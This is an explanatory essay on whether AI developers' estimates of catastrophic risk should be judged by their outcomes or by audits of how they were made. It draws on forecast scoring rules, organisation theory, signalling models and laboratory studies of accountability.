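# Process accountability and outcome accountability for judging risk estimates

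## The two kinds of accountability and the estimates that never resolve

Accountability means that one party has to answer to another for what it does. In *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, Tetlock and Mellers define it by asking who answers to whom, for what, under which ground rules, and with what consequences for success or failure. For example, a company that develops AI models might answer to a regulator for its risk estimate, meaning a stated probability or expected frequency of a specified harm over a specified period. If the regulator found the estimate inadequate, the company would have to delay its next model.

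Systems of accountability differ most in what they hold people accountable for. Under process accountability, the evaluator judges how someone reached an estimate or decision, regardless of what happens afterward. A restaurant hygiene inspector, for example, checks fridge temperatures and hand-washing, and can fail a kitchen that has made no one ill. Under outcome accountability, the evaluator judges how well the estimate matched what happened, regardless of how the person reached it. A salesperson on pure commission works under this kind of rule. Hybrid accountability counts both, with a stated weight for each, like a mathematics exam that awards three marks for the working and two for the answer.

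*Process Versus Outcome Accountability* (Patil, Vieider and Tetlock, 2014) documents how managers in schools, hospitals, audit firms, sales departments and intelligence agencies argue about the right mixture of the two kinds of accountability. Most of the systems they end up with are hybrids. In finance, process rules sometimes limit what employees may do instead of counting as one factor in their evaluation. Tetlock and Mellers give the example of guidelines on risk-adjusted return on capital, which cap the risk that employees may take with the firm's money. Employees who make the most money within the cap earn the most, but someone who makes a great deal by breaking it can lose their job.

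Process standards also exist for judgments about uncertain events. In 2007 the US Director of National Intelligence issued a list for intelligence analysts. Analysts must describe how reliable their sources are, express their uncertainty, separate evidence from assumption, consider alternatives, argue logically and explain changes of view. Accuracy comes last, with the caveat that it is sometimes hard to establish and can be judged only in retrospect.

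A common reason for preferring process accountability is that good decisions can turn out badly, and judging a decision by its luck is what psychologists call outcome bias. Estimates of catastrophic risk have a more basic problem, because there may never be an outcome to judge them by.

### How to score a probability

Outcome accountability needs forecasts that resolve. A forecast resolves when it becomes known whether the event happened, so that somebody can score it. The usual measure is the Brier score, after the meteorologist Glenn Brier, who proposed it in 1950. It is the squared distance between the probability forecast and what happened, summed over the options; 0 is best and 2 is worst. A forecaster who gives rain a 70% chance, and so gives a dry day 30%, scores (1 − 0.7)² + (0 − 0.3)² = 0.18 if it rains and 0.98 if it does not. (Some authors count only one of the two options, which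 halves every figure.)

The Brier score suits accountability because it rewards honesty on average. Suppose that the true probability of an event is *p* and the forecaster reports *q*. The expected score is then

2*p*(1 − *p*) + 2(*p* − *q*)².

The forecaster controls only the second term, and makes it zero by reporting *q* = *p*. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (2021) defines a rule as strictly proper if the honest report has a strictly better expected score than any other report. This guarantee covers only the expected score, so a dishonest figure may well score better in a single case. It also assumes that the forecaster cares only about the expected score. *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) points out that a rule that is proper for a risk-neutral forecaster need not be proper for a risk-averse one.

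The Brier score combines two different skills, calibration and discrimination. Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. When a calibrated forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain, it rains about 70% of the time. Discrimination is the ability to give higher probabilities to events that happen than to those that do not. *The Manokhin Probability Matrix* (2026) argues that the aggregate score hides too much, and notes that a forecaster who announces the long-run average every morning has good calibration but no discrimination. The mean Brier score equals miscalibration minus discrimination, plus an uncertainty term that depends on how often the event occurs and not on the forecaster. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) applies this kind of split to rival forecasts of solar flares and finds clear differences in their calibration.

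Measures of accuracy can mislead when events are rare. *Methodological and conceptual challenges in rare and severe event forecast verification* (Ebert and Milne, 2022) discusses Sergeant John Finley of the US Army Signal Corps, who issued 2,803 tornado predictions in the spring of 1884 and got 2,708 of them right, a success rate of over 96%. Critics quickly pointed out that always predicting "no tornado" would have been right 98.2% of the time. Finley did have skill, since 28 of his 100 predictions of a tornado came true, about 15 times as many as expected by chance. Showing this required a better measure than the share of correct predictions, and a record that included 51 actual tornadoes. An AI developer has no catastrophes in its record and every reason to avoid them, so its estimates of catastrophic risk can't be checked in the same way.

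### Two developers and ten quiet years

Take two developers with similar systems. Developer A reports a 1% yearly risk that its systems cause a catastrophe, and developer B reports 0.01%.

Informed people can disagree about a risk by a factor of a hundred. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on existential risks (threats to humanity's survival) for subject specialists and "superforecasters", generalists with strong records of prediction. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, compares the two groups' estimates of the risk of extinction from AI by 2100. A quarter of the AI experts put the risk at 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters put it at least a hundred times lower. The participants had four months to debate and incentives to share their best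 arguments, but *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither group materially changed the other's views.

Ten years without a catastrophe have a probability of 0.99¹⁰, or 0.904, if the annual risk is 1%, and 0.9999¹⁰, or 0.999, if it is 0.01%. Such a record therefore favours the lower figure by a factor of only 1.1. An observer who started at even odds between the two figures would then assign the lower one a probability of 52.5%. It would take about 300 years without a catastrophe to favour the lower figure by a factor of 20.

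The Brier scores are more troubling, because they do separate the developers, and in the wrong direction.

| | A reports 1% | B reports 0.01% |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of ten quiet years, if the figure is right | 0.904 | 0.999 |
| Brier score in a quiet year | 0.0002 | 0.00000002 |
| Brier score in a year with a catastrophe | 1.9602 | 1.9996 |
| Expected yearly Brier score, if the true risk is 1% | 0.019800 | 0.019996 |

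In every quiet year B gets the better score, even if the true risk is 1%. A's honest estimate still has the better expected score, as the last row shows, but only because of the year of the catastrophe. If that catastrophe is human extinction, nobody will be left to compute the score. The third row then doesn't matter to the developer, who is only ever scored in years when the lower estimate does better. Under those conditions, a strictly proper scoring rule rewards the developer that reports zero.

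Splitting the score into its parts gives the same result. In a record with no catastrophes, the observed frequency is zero and there are no differences between cases to detect. The entire score is therefore miscalibration measured against zero, which makes any positive estimate look too high.

A catastrophe that left survivors would be strong evidence for A's estimate over B's, because it is a hundred times more likely under A's. But that evidence would come after both companies had used their estimates to decide what to release. If A adds safeguards because of its 1% estimate, a decade without a catastrophe may reflect those safeguards rather than an error in the estimate. Tetlock and Mellers include such self-negating prophecies among the standard objections to scoring analysts on accuracy.

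*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) recommends a logarithmic scoring rule for work on existential risk. The score is the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened. This rule is much more sensitive to differences between very low probabilities. In a catastrophe year, A would score −4.6 and B −9.2, and a developer that had reported zero would receive an infinite penalty. That is a real improvement for disasters that leave survivors. But B still scores better in each quiet year, with −0.0001 against A's −0.01, and after an extinction nobody would be left to impose a penalty of any size.

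Looking only at the disasters that occurred and asking who had warned of them doesn't help either, because it favours anyone who predicts disaster every time. Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues conclude in *Forecaster's Dilemma* that it is bound to discredit skilful forecasters when events are hard to predict.

A developer's risk team could instead build a record on ordinary questions that resolve within months, then ask the public to trust its answer to the extraordinary one. Narayanan and Kapoor object that skill at predicting elections may not carry over to an unprecedented event. They also give a thought experiment about small probabilities, in which forecaster F always reports the true probability and forecaster G does the same but never goes below 1%. For a 95% chance that F outscores G, each would have to make on the order of a hundred million forecasts under the logarithmic rule,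 or about a trillion under the Brier score.

Much of that second number comes from having F and G forecast different events, so that luck in which questions each one gets outweighs the small difference between F and G. If both answered the same questions, a rough calculation brings the Brier figure down to about a hundred thousand, which is still more resolved forecasts than a risk team is likely to collect. People who believe in forecasting skill share some of this doubt. *False Dichotomy Alert* (2022), which Tetlock co-wrote, concedes that it is unclear how much the methods that produce good everyday forecasters can improve judgments of rare, high-impact events.

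### Auditing the analysis instead

If the outcome cannot be used to check a risk estimate, an evaluator can still examine how the developer arrived at it. A process audit is an outside examination of the methods, inputs and documentation behind the estimate. An auditor would ask A and B where each input came from, which routes to catastrophe they left out, whether their tests support their conclusions, and whether anyone inside the company disagreed. The auditor could then write an opinion or assign a process score, a number or grade for the quality of the analysis regardless of the outcome. Outside reviewers have begun to examine developers' risk reports, in which companies assess their models' risks and present their evidence.

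Another substitute is "reciprocal scoring", favoured by Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, which rewards teams of proven forecasters for predicting the median judgment of another such team. Feedback then arrives in days instead of decades, but it shows only what other good forecasters think, and the three advise treating it as an imperfect proxy. An audit has the advantage of producing reasons that outsiders can inspect. Narayanan and Kapoor demand such reasons from anyone who wants to base policy on a probability, because a government that imposes burdens on people owes them an explanation. They also doubt that anyone can give a good explanation for an estimate of extinction risk from AI, since such an extinction has no close precedents and there is no reliable theory from which to derive a number. If they are right, an auditor can show that the justification is missing but has no established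 method for checking the estimate.

Three questions about process audits are easy to confuse, but a favourable answer to one is not evidence for a favourable answer to the others.

The prospect of an audit may make analysts more accurate, since someone who expects to explain an estimate has a reason to check the arithmetic and look for contrary evidence. Researchers can test this by placing analysts under different regimes and scoring them on questions with known answers. The laboratory experiments on accountability mostly address this question. However, we would learn nothing about the reviewers from an improvement. Pupils, for example, may do better sums when they have to show their working, even if the teacher never reads it.

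A reviewer could audit the analyses behind A and B with the final numbers blacked out. Whether the reviewer can tell which analysis deserves more trust depends partly on inter-rater reliability, the extent to which different reviewers give the same analysis the same grade. It also depends on predictive validity, the extent to which a process score predicts accuracy where researchers can measure accuracy. Reviewers can agree with one another and still be wrong, for instance if they all reward length and footnotes. Even a valid score might not show whether A or B is better, because two careful teams could both earn high marks and still produce estimates that differ by a factor of a hundred.

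A developer may deliberately report a lower risk than it believes, and an audit may not deter it. Suppose B's estimate is the product of five uncertain factors, and for each one B picks a value 2.5 times lower than its best guess. Together these choices divide the result by about 98, so B could get from 1% to 0.01% without stating anything false. An auditor who checks the factors one at a time may find all five values defensible. To catch the understatement, the auditor would have to notice that every choice leans the same way, or see the internal drafts with the original guesses. For the audit to deter the developer, the developer would also have to fear the consequences of being caught. An experiment on volunteers with no stake in a low number cannot measure any of this. A duty to keep the drafts might deter a company from understating its figure without making an honest analyst more accurate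 or helping a reviewer choose between two honest estimates.

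## What organisation theory and economics predict

An auditor who judges the method behind an estimate relies on somebody knowing what a good method looks like. In *A Conceptual Framework for the Design of Organizational Control Mechanisms*, Ouchi (1979) asks when organisations can count on this, starting with the parts division of a large company. Each year, 22 people in its purchasing department bought about 100,000 items from some 3,000 manufacturers. The warehouse needed about 1,400 people to store and ship them, around 150 of them managers. The purchasers could collect bids and compare prices, so their supervisor had little to check. The warehouse foremen had no prices to go by, so they had to watch people work and compare what they saw with a set of rules.

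### Results, behaviour or shared norms

Ouchi reasons that an organisation can monitor only what people do and what results from it. It can control people by results only if it can measure those results, and by behaviour only if it knows which actions produce the results it wants. Each condition may or may not hold, which makes four cases, and he gives an example of each.

| | Knows how actions produce results | Does not know |
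|---|---|---|
| **Can measure results** | Control by either (the Apollo moon programme) | Control by results (a fashion boutique) |
| **Cannot measure results** | Control by behaviour (a tin-can plant) | Shared norms and ceremony (a research laboratory) |

Nobody can write down the rules for choosing dresses that will sell, but a boutique can judge each buyer by sales, markdowns and profit margin. In a tin-can plant, a supervisor who sees every machine and worker following the prescribed steps knows that the cans are being made properly without inspecting them. The Apollo programme could also have been judged by its outcome, since everyone would know whether the capsule came back. Instead, hundreds of ground controllers monitored every step, because even one failure would have been too damaging. Apollo is a limited precedent for process accountability in AI, because its engineers could specify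 every step to the moon and back.

A research laboratory cannot judge its scientists by their behaviour or their results, because no rules of behaviour lead reliably to discoveries and it may take 50 years to see what a discovery was worth. It therefore hires people whose long training has taught them the values of their profession, and maintains those values through seminars, conferences and journal articles. Ouchi calls this "clan" control. He admits that these rituals may look quaint or even harmful, but asks what else an organisation could do if it can measure neither behaviour nor results.

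Catastrophe estimates belong in the bottom row, because nobody can measure their accuracy in time to use it. Their column is harder to determine, because it depends on whether analysts know how to produce a good estimate. If they do, an auditor can work like the supervisor in the tin-can plant. Otherwise the audit is a ceremony, and its usefulness depends on the values of the people taking part.

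Ouchi argues that under clan control, people can tolerate not knowing how well others perform only if their goals hardly differ. Ouchi (1980), in *Markets, Bureaucracies, and Clans*, states the same condition for clans to be efficient. A scientist and a laboratory director may both want discoveries. The goals of a developer that earns money from a release and a regulator that answers to the public differ much more, so shared norms are a weak basis for trusting the developer's risk estimate. Ouchi suggests that fast-growing technologies may need clan control, but he also lists growth and staff turnover among the things that undermine it. A more promising example is his account of hospitals, which can't easily assess individual doctors and nurses and rely on professions that certify their members' integrity as well as their skill. An independent profession of risk analysts could play a similar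 role, provided that its members did not depend on developers for their next job.

### Whether there is a sound method to audit

Narayanan and Kapoor would put estimates of extinction from AI in the right-hand column. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they consider the ways a forecaster might justify a probability to a sceptic and reject each one for such estimates.

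A forecaster can estimate a risk from past cases, as a car insurer does with the accident records of similar drivers. Choosing different records might change the insurer's estimate by perhaps 20%. To estimate the risk of extinction from AI, people have used the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that none of these helps with the main uncertainties, which are whether anyone will build a superintelligent system (one far more capable than people) and whether people would lose control of it.

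A forecaster can also derive a probability from a theory. Narayanan and Kapoor accept such estimates for asteroid impacts, as an exception. Scientists have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate from them to the frequency of large ones that nobody has seen. Data from nuclear tests help them estimate how large an impact must be to darken the skies and ruin agriculture. The future of AI depends on technical progress and governance, and there are no similar relationships from which to predict either. Some researchers have tried to estimate how much computing power a human-level system would need by comparing it with the brain, but this rests on much weaker assumptions and leaves out the question of control.

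Narayanan and Kapoor distrust personal judgment where there is little evidence to draw on. When they read the rationales from the 2022 existential-risk tournament, they found mostly everyday speculation and no quantitative models of how powerful AI might turn out badly. Even a good model would be incomplete, because no model can give the probability that it is itself wrong.

They aim this argument at people who cite high probabilities as a reason to restrict AI, and they set aside the reasons forecasters might guess too low. They don't object to companies using forecasts for their own decisions. But a developer that publishes a low estimate to justify a release is asking the public to rely on it, and the lack of precedents and theory is as much of a problem for an estimate of 0.01% as for one of 1%.

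One reply is that critics can challenge a structured model part by part, even if nobody can check the total. Suppose developer B from the previous section breaks its 0.01% into three factors. It puts the yearly chance that a capable group tries to use its system for a mass attack at 50%, the chance that the safeguards fail to stop the group at 2%, and the chance that the attack then causes a catastrophe at 1%.

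The second factor might come from tests in which hired attackers got past the safeguards 10 times in 500 attempts. The 95% confidence interval for that rate is roughly 1% to 4%. An auditor can check the count and ask whether the hired attackers were as skilled and persistent as real ones would be. There may be no data for the third factor. If informed people put it between 0.1% and 10%, the total could be between 0.001% and 0.1%, however careful the tests were. The model also leaves out other routes to catastrophe, such as theft of the system.

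This reply therefore succeeds only in part. Breaking up the estimate shows which parts are doubtful and lets critics correct some of the inputs, which a bare 0.01% would not, but it doesn't supply a basis for the weakest factor. How much an auditor can check depends on the harm, and Narayanan and Kapoor themselves treat the lack of precedents as a matter of degree. An auditor can check more of an estimate for a catastrophe that would unfold like a known kind of accident or crime than of one for extinction through loss of control. Probabilistic risk assessment, which engineers use to break disasters into chains of events and some researchers want to apply to AI, has the same limit. "No sound method is known" is too strong for much of the work behind an estimate, but it may be true of the factor that matters most.

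### Procedures that come apart from the work

Sound methods can exist on paper without affecting anything. *Institutionalized Organizations* (Meyer and Rowan, 1977) explains how this can happen even if nobody intends to deceive.

Laws, professions and public opinion come to define what a responsible organisation has, such as a personnel department or a safety programme. Organisations that adopt these gain legitimacy, resources and a defence against charges of negligence, whether or not the procedures do any good. But following the procedures strictly often interferes with the work, and an organisation that openly dropped them would lose legitimacy. So it keeps them officially and lets people work differently in practice. Because inspection would expose the gap, people inside and outside the organisation learn to assume one another's good faith instead of checking. AcaWiki's *Institutionalized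 organizations*, a summary of the article, quotes the proposition that such organisations try to minimise inspection by both their own managers and outsiders.

An AI developer could easily set up a risk team, adopt the template that auditors expect and hold a review meeting before each launch, yet still set the launch date entirely by what competitors were doing. The team might do honest work, and an auditor who read its documents would find them in order. To learn whether the estimates affected launches, the auditor would have to compare the date of the estimate with the date of the release decision, or ask when an estimate last delayed a product.

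Meyer and Rowan offer a theory of why procedures spread, supported by earlier field research that found wide gaps between organisations' rules and their daily work. They do not claim that procedures adopted for legitimacy are useless. If organisations adopt a procedure regardless of whether it works, its popularity is not evidence for or against it.

### Why a watched expert plays safe

Even an audit that examines the actual analysis can distort it. Prat (2005), in *The Wrong Kind of Transparency*, models an expert who wants to seem competent and a reviewer who must infer her ability from what he sees. In this model, the reviewer benefits from seeing the consequences of the expert's actions, but seeing the actions themselves can do harm. Some actions look more competent than others, and the expert may choose one of those over the action her own evidence supports.

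Prat's numerical example is abstract, but it can be applied to an analyst choosing between a standard method and an unusual one. Half of all AI systems suit the standard method, and the other half need the unusual one. Half of all analysts are able and the rest are weak, but none of them knows which kind she is. An able analyst always recognises a system that suits the standard method, but when a system needs the unusual one, her private evidence is no better than a coin toss. A weak analyst's private evidence is no better than a coin toss for either kind of system.

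Suppose first that the reviewer sees only whether the choice was right. If analysts follow their evidence, able ones are right 3/4 of the time and weak ones 1/2 of the time, or 5/8 overall. A success raises the reviewer's probability that the analyst is able from 1/2 to 3/5, and a failure lowers it to 1/3. (The March 2005 text of Prat's paper gives 2/5 for a failure, apparently a slip that does not affect the argument.) The analyst gains from being right, so she follows her evidence.

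Now let the reviewer see the choice of method as well. Able analysts who follow their evidence never use the unusual method on a system that suits the standard one, so anyone who makes that mistake must be weak. The opposite mistake gives nothing away, because able and weak analysts make it equally often. Take an analyst whose evidence points to the unusual method. Her evidence is right with probability 2/3. The reviewer's expected belief in her ability is then

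- 2/3 × 1/2 + 1/3 × 0 = 1/3 if she follows her evidence;
- 2/3 × 1/2 + 1/3 × 2/3 = 5/9 if she uses the standard method anyway.

She and everyone else use the standard method, and they are now right only half the time instead of 5/8 of the time. The reviewer also loses, because he can no longer learn anything about who is able.

So far the reviewer has always found out which method was right. Prat also considers cases where the reviewer may not find out, and concludes that only the fear of visible failure deters an expert from conforming. The example shows why if we change one number, so that able analysts recognise 80% of the systems that need the unusual method. The table gives the reviewer's expected belief in the ability of an analyst whose evidence points to that method.

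| | She follows her evidence | She uses the standard method |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer learns which method was right | 0.44 | 0.39 |
| Reviewer never learns | 0.44 | 0.55 |

If the reviewer will learn the result, the estimator follows her evidence even though he is watching. If he will never learn it, as with estimates of catastrophic risk, she does better by playing safe.

Prat infers that organisations should not reveal a decision before its consequences are visible. Prat notes that Sweden's freedom-of-information law keeps material on a public decision closed until the government has implemented it. For a catastrophe that may never come, Prat's rule would mean keeping the analysis secret indefinitely.

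The model assumes that the reviewer sees the analyst's choice but not her reasons, so it overstates the pressure to conform when she can show them. An analyst who can show an auditor test results in favour of the unusual method has less need to play safe. The pressure should be strongest where she relies on judgment that she cannot document, as she often does for factors without data. It may push estimates up or down, depending on what her colleagues regard as competent. There is also little empirical support for the model. Prat cites a 1992 study in which pension funds did worse than mutual funds, although professional investors watched the pension funds more closely, and says only that this is consistent with his prediction.

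### What an expensive justification reveals

A reviewer who can't follow an analysis might still learn something from the fact that somebody spent resources on it. Stephenson (2006), in *A Costly Signaling Theory of Hard Look Review*, makes this argument about American judges, who review technical regulations without technical training. Under "hard look" review, a court asks whether a government agency has explained its rule properly, rather than deciding whether the rule is good.

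Courts can demand detailed explanations from agencies. In 1991 a federal appeals court struck down the Environmental Protection Agency's ban on asbestos products and asked for a fuller discussion of matters such as substitute products and exposure estimates. A year later another court threw out the Occupational Safety and Health Administration's exposure limits for 428 workplace contaminants because the agency had not explained the risk from each substance. The judges conceded that the agency lacked the resources to do so.

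Defenders of hard look review believe it makes agencies think harder. Critics answer that agency lawyers can make any decision look well reasoned after the fact, and that judges cannot tell a good technical explanation from a bad one. The legal scholar Thomas McGarity thinks the judges in the asbestos case almost certainly got it wrong. Stephenson assumes for the sake of argument that the critics are right on both points, and also that good explanations are expensive, as they complain. He argues that this expense can make an explanation informative even to a judge who does not understand it.

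An agency will write a thorough explanation only if it expects the rule to be worth the effort. The judge can't assess the content, but she can see its detail, polish and length. She takes these as a rough sign of how much effort the agency made, and concludes that it values the rule highly. If the agency and the court tend to value the same things, the rule is more likely to be one that the court would accept. Some economists explain advertising in the same way, since a firm that expects customers to come back can afford to spend more on attracting them.

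This argument is much weaker for AI developers. Suppose that a release is worth either $50 million or $5 million to a developer, and that a convincing risk report costs $10 million. The developer will pay for the report only if the release is worth $50 million, so the regulator can infer from the report that the release is valuable to the developer. That would be encouraging if the developer were a public agency, but for a company it is little evidence of safety. It could even be a bad sign if the systems that earn the most can also do the most damage. Stephenson's argument requires the two sides' preferences to be positively correlated, much as Ouchi's clans need similar goals, and for a commercial release they may not be.

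The report also has to cost the right amount to be informative. If every release were worth $500 million, all developers would pay for the report and the regulator would learn nothing from it. The same would happen if a language model could write an impressive report for a few dollars. The regulator would learn more about risk from a requirement that costs less to meet with a safe system than with a dangerous one, such as a long trial in front of outside observers. But the reviewer would again need expertise to judge the trial.

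### The dispute over intelligence analysts

The practical arguments on both sides come together in the chapter by Tetlock and Mellers on how US intelligence agencies should judge their analysts.

Supporters of process accountability think it unfair to reward or punish analysts for luck. Analysts who fear being punished for bad luck may stay close to the consensus, reasoning that their bosses can't fire everyone, or defend a failed forecast as right but early. It can also be hard to say who was right. Tetlock and Mellers ask how to score someone who said in 1988 that the Soviet Union would break up within ten years but not within five. It broke up in 1991, so the forecast was wrong, but most experts had been further off.

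People also manipulate measures of results. When the food company H. J. Heinz paid its division managers bonuses only if earnings had risen since the year before, managers changed the timing of shipments and paid in advance for services, which harmed the company as a whole. Managers of analysts could do something similar by adding easy questions. A team with an average Brier score of 0.40 on ten hard questions could add ninety near-certain ones, scoring about 0.02 on each, and its average would improve to 0.058 without any gain in skill.

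Supporters of outcome accountability answer that a rough measure with known faults is much better than none. They expect process rules to become ritual, with colleagues approving one another's work behind what Tetlock and Mellers call a "Potemkin-village" front. Analysts may also put their effort into looking rigorous to their superiors instead of studying the world. An orthodox majority can use process rules to punish dissent by calling an unpopular analysis deficient. Under outcome accountability, dissenters have some hope that their record of accuracy will later vindicate them, and analysts are free to use methods that the rulebook does not mention.

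Judging by outcomes can also mislead if critics look only at the latest failure. Tetlock and Mellers, in *Intelligent Management of Intelligence Agencies*, call this "accountability ping-pong". Critics blamed the agencies for missing a threat after the attacks of 11 September 2001, then for seeing weapons that did not exist after the invasion of Iraq. An agency can respond to the first complaint by issuing more warnings and to the second by issuing fewer, without improving its discrimination, meaning its ability to tell real threats from false ones. Likewise, a developer criticised for missing a risk could double all its estimates and be no better at identifying which of its systems was dangerous. Drawing on Meyer and Rowan, Tetlock and Mellers add that agencies under this kind of attack may also obscure their track records or set up offices mainly to reassure critics.

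Tetlock and Mellers leave open how to balance process and outcome accountability. The balance depends on how much room analysts have to improve, and on whether process rules are more likely to become empty ritual than outcome measures are to result in analysts being punished for bad luck or resorting to trickery. They argue that carefully measured doses of outcome accountability can offset many of the ways in which process accountability fails. A developer can't judge its analysts by outcomes on a catastrophe estimate, but it could do so on the nearer-term questions that feed into the estimate, such as how often outsiders will get past a new safeguard in its first six months.

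## Laboratory experiments on process and outcome accountability

Arguments about intelligence agencies are hard to settle by comparing agencies, because those that judge their staff differently also differ in many other ways. In a laboratory, an experimenter can give two groups the same task, tell one that it will have to explain its method and the other that it will be judged only on accuracy, and compare their answers.

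Accountability in these experiments is usually mild. In their 1999 review of the field, Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock define it as the expectation that one may have to justify oneself to others, which a few lines of instructions can create. The participants are usually students. *Accountability and the Quality of Regulatory Judgment Processes*, which describes an unusual experiment on professional regulators, cites a 2019 review by Aleksovska and colleagues in which 83% of the studies took place in a laboratory and 73% used student samples.

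On the whole, the experiments favour process accountability. Patil and colleagues list studies in which it made people less attached to failing projects, better calibrated, more attentive and more thorough. Some of these results look much weaker on closer inspection.

### Persisting with a failing investment

People who have put money into a failing project often put in more, partly because stopping would mean admitting a mistake. A developer might be tempted to do the same after spending a billion dollars on a model that then does badly in safety tests. *Deescalation Strategies* (Simonson and Staw, 1992) compared several ways of making decision makers more responsive to evidence about a losing project. Making a bad outcome less threatening was one of the most effective. Judging people on how they had made their decisions also reduced their commitment to the project, whereas holding them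 accountable for outcomes increased it.

The usual explanation is that people want to justify their earlier choices. A manager held accountable for results needs the project to succeed, and spending more money preserves the chance that it will. A manager held accountable for the method can close the project and still get a good evaluation.

This result has not held up. FORRT's *Deescalation strategies*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, records one attempt to repeat the experiment, by Schulz-Hardt and colleagues in 2021, and marks it as failed. They first kept as close as possible to the original materials and procedure and did not find the original effects. They then ran a second experiment with a stronger accountability manipulation, which should have made any effect easier to see. Had the original result held up, it would be encouraging for process audits, because the decision makers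 had a stake in one answer, as a developer does. The effect may still exist in some settings, but the original result is not a good reason to expect that process audits will make companies more willing to shelve a product.

### Better probabilities without better accuracy

In 1996 Siegel-Jacobs and Yates published two experiments in which people judged other people's attitudes. The experiments measured calibration, discrimination and overall accuracy. Process accountability improved calibration in the first experiment and discrimination in the second, but it did not improve overall accuracy in either. Patil and colleagues cite this work as evidence that process accountability produces better-calibrated probabilities, but only the first experiment supports that claim.

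A group's calibration can improve with little change in its average Brier score. Suppose that half of the events happen, which puts the uncertainty term of the score at 0.50. If the group's miscalibration falls from 0.04 to 0.02 while its discrimination falls from 0.10 to 0.09, its average score changes only from 0.44 to 0.43. Ordinary differences between participants could easily hide a change of that size.

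Siegel-Jacobs and Yates also found that people who had to account for their process used irrelevant information more often, which may be a drawback of this kind of accountability. Someone who expects questions about a judgment may feel safer having used all the information available, relevant or not.

Other experiments did find gains in accuracy. Brtek and Motowidlo (2002) asked people to judge managers' leadership potential from an interview. Those who had to justify how they reached their judgments were more accurate than those accountable for outcomes. Differences in how attentively they followed the interview, for instance by taking notes, could explain this.

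The timing of accountability also seems to matter. In *Accountability and Judgment Processes in a Personality Prediction Task* (1987), participants read test-takers' answers to a personality test and predicted how the test-takers would behave. Some were told before reading that they would have to justify themselves, some were told only afterwards, and the rest never had to. The first group formed more complex impressions, predicted more accurately and had more appropriate confidence than either of the others. The second group could still defend their impressions but had already formed them. If this carries over to risk analysis, an audit can improve an estimate only if the analysts know about it when they start work. Analysts who learn of it after finishing the report would mostly just find better ways to defend the estimate they already had.

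### Features that add up and features that interact

De Langhe, van Osselaer and Wierenga (2011), in *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance*, suspected that process accountability helps with only some kinds of problem. They distinguish between predicting by working out how much each feature of a case contributes and adding up the contributions, and predicting by remembering similar cases and how those turned out. Adding up is easier to explain to an interviewer, so process accountability might encourage it, but this method works only if the outcome really is the sum of the features' contributions.

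De Langhe's doctoral thesis, *Contingencies*, gives the fullest account of their three experiments. In the first, 131 undergraduates predicted how popular mobile phones would be with elderly customers. The phones differed in colour, shape and number of buttons. After each of 120 predictions, the participants saw the phone's actual popularity, so they could learn from their mistakes.

Half of the design used an additive task, in which the three features were worth 3, 2 and 1 points on top of a base of 1. The other half used a configural task, in which each feature's effect depends on the others. The table shows each phone's popularity before the experimenters added random variation.

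| Features the phone has | Additive task | Configural task |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1.0 |
| Third only | 2 | 4.3 |
| Second only | 3 | 6.3 |
| Second and third | 4 | 7.0 |
| First only | 4 | 7.0 |
| First and third | 5 | 6.3 |
| First and second | 6 | 4.3 |
| All three | 7 | 1.0 |

In the configural task, the first feature makes the least popular phone one of the most popular, but it makes a phone that already has the other two features much less popular. No feature affects popularity on average across all the phones, so a participant who tries to give each feature a fixed value will learn nothing useful.

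The experimenters told the process group to expect an interview about how they made their predictions and a score for the quality of their justifications. They told the outcome group to expect a score for accuracy alone. Everyone signed a form allowing the experimenters to share their score with other participants and instructors. The second experiment repeated this design with 87 students, and the third tested 86 students on an additive task with four features. The table compares the two groups' root mean square error, a measure of typical error size that gives large errors extra weight.

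| | Popularity scale | Process group's error, additive task | Process group's error, configural task |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 0–8 | 0.21 lower | 0.04 higher (not significant) |
| Second experiment | 0–10 | 0.27 lower | No significant difference |
| Third experiment | 0–10 | 0.33 lower | Not tested |

The figures for the first experiment were calculated from the regression coefficients in the thesis. The advantage in the additive task is moderate, roughly 0.6 to 0.7 standard deviations each time. If we picked one person at random from each group, the one from the process group would be more accurate about two times in three.

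De Langhe and his co-authors found that the advantage of process accountability disappeared in configural tasks. Neither configural comparison came close to significance (p > 0.61 and p > 0.54), so the thesis doesn't support Patil and colleagues' statement that outcome accountability "increased performance on configural tasks".

In the first experiment, the process group also reported thinking more systematically than the outcome group, averaging 3.82 on a five-point scale against 3.54. This was true in both tasks, but more systematic thinking was associated with greater accuracy only in the additive task. In the configural task, an auditor could not have used signs of careful thought to tell who was predicting well.

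On the additive task in the second experiment, students who had scored lower on a short test of analytical reasoning did better under process accountability than under outcome accountability, while high scorers did equally well under either. The third experiment found the same pattern using a questionnaire about rational thinking style. Mathematical models fitted to each student's predictions in that experiment suggested that process accountability had led the less analytical students to add up the features more consistently. Professional risk analysts probably resemble the high scorers, in which case they have less to gain from process accountability.

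Catastrophe estimates often involve interactions. Developer B in the previous section multiplied the chance of an attempted attack by the chance that the safeguards fail, so the safeguards mattered more when an attack was more likely. An analyst who knows this can write down the multiplication, but the students had to discover the pattern for themselves. The configural result is therefore more relevant to the judgments that go into a risk model, such as how several small weaknesses in a system might combine, than to the model itself.

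A more serious difference is that both groups of students saw the right answer after every prediction while they were learning, so even the group accountable for its method was learning from outcomes. An analyst who estimates catastrophic risk never gets this feedback. The experiments show what process accountability can add when people also get feedback, and it may help less when they don't.

### Whether process accountability helps or outcome accountability hurts

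De Langhe and his co-authors compared process accountability with outcome accountability but had no control group with neither. If the process group does better in such a comparison, justifying a method may have helped it, or being scored on results may have harmed the outcome group.

For catastrophe estimates, it matters which explanation is true because analysts without a process audit would face no accountability at all, rather than a working system of outcome accountability. If the earlier advantage of process accountability came entirely from avoiding the harm of outcome accountability, an audit would not help analysts who were never going to face that harm.

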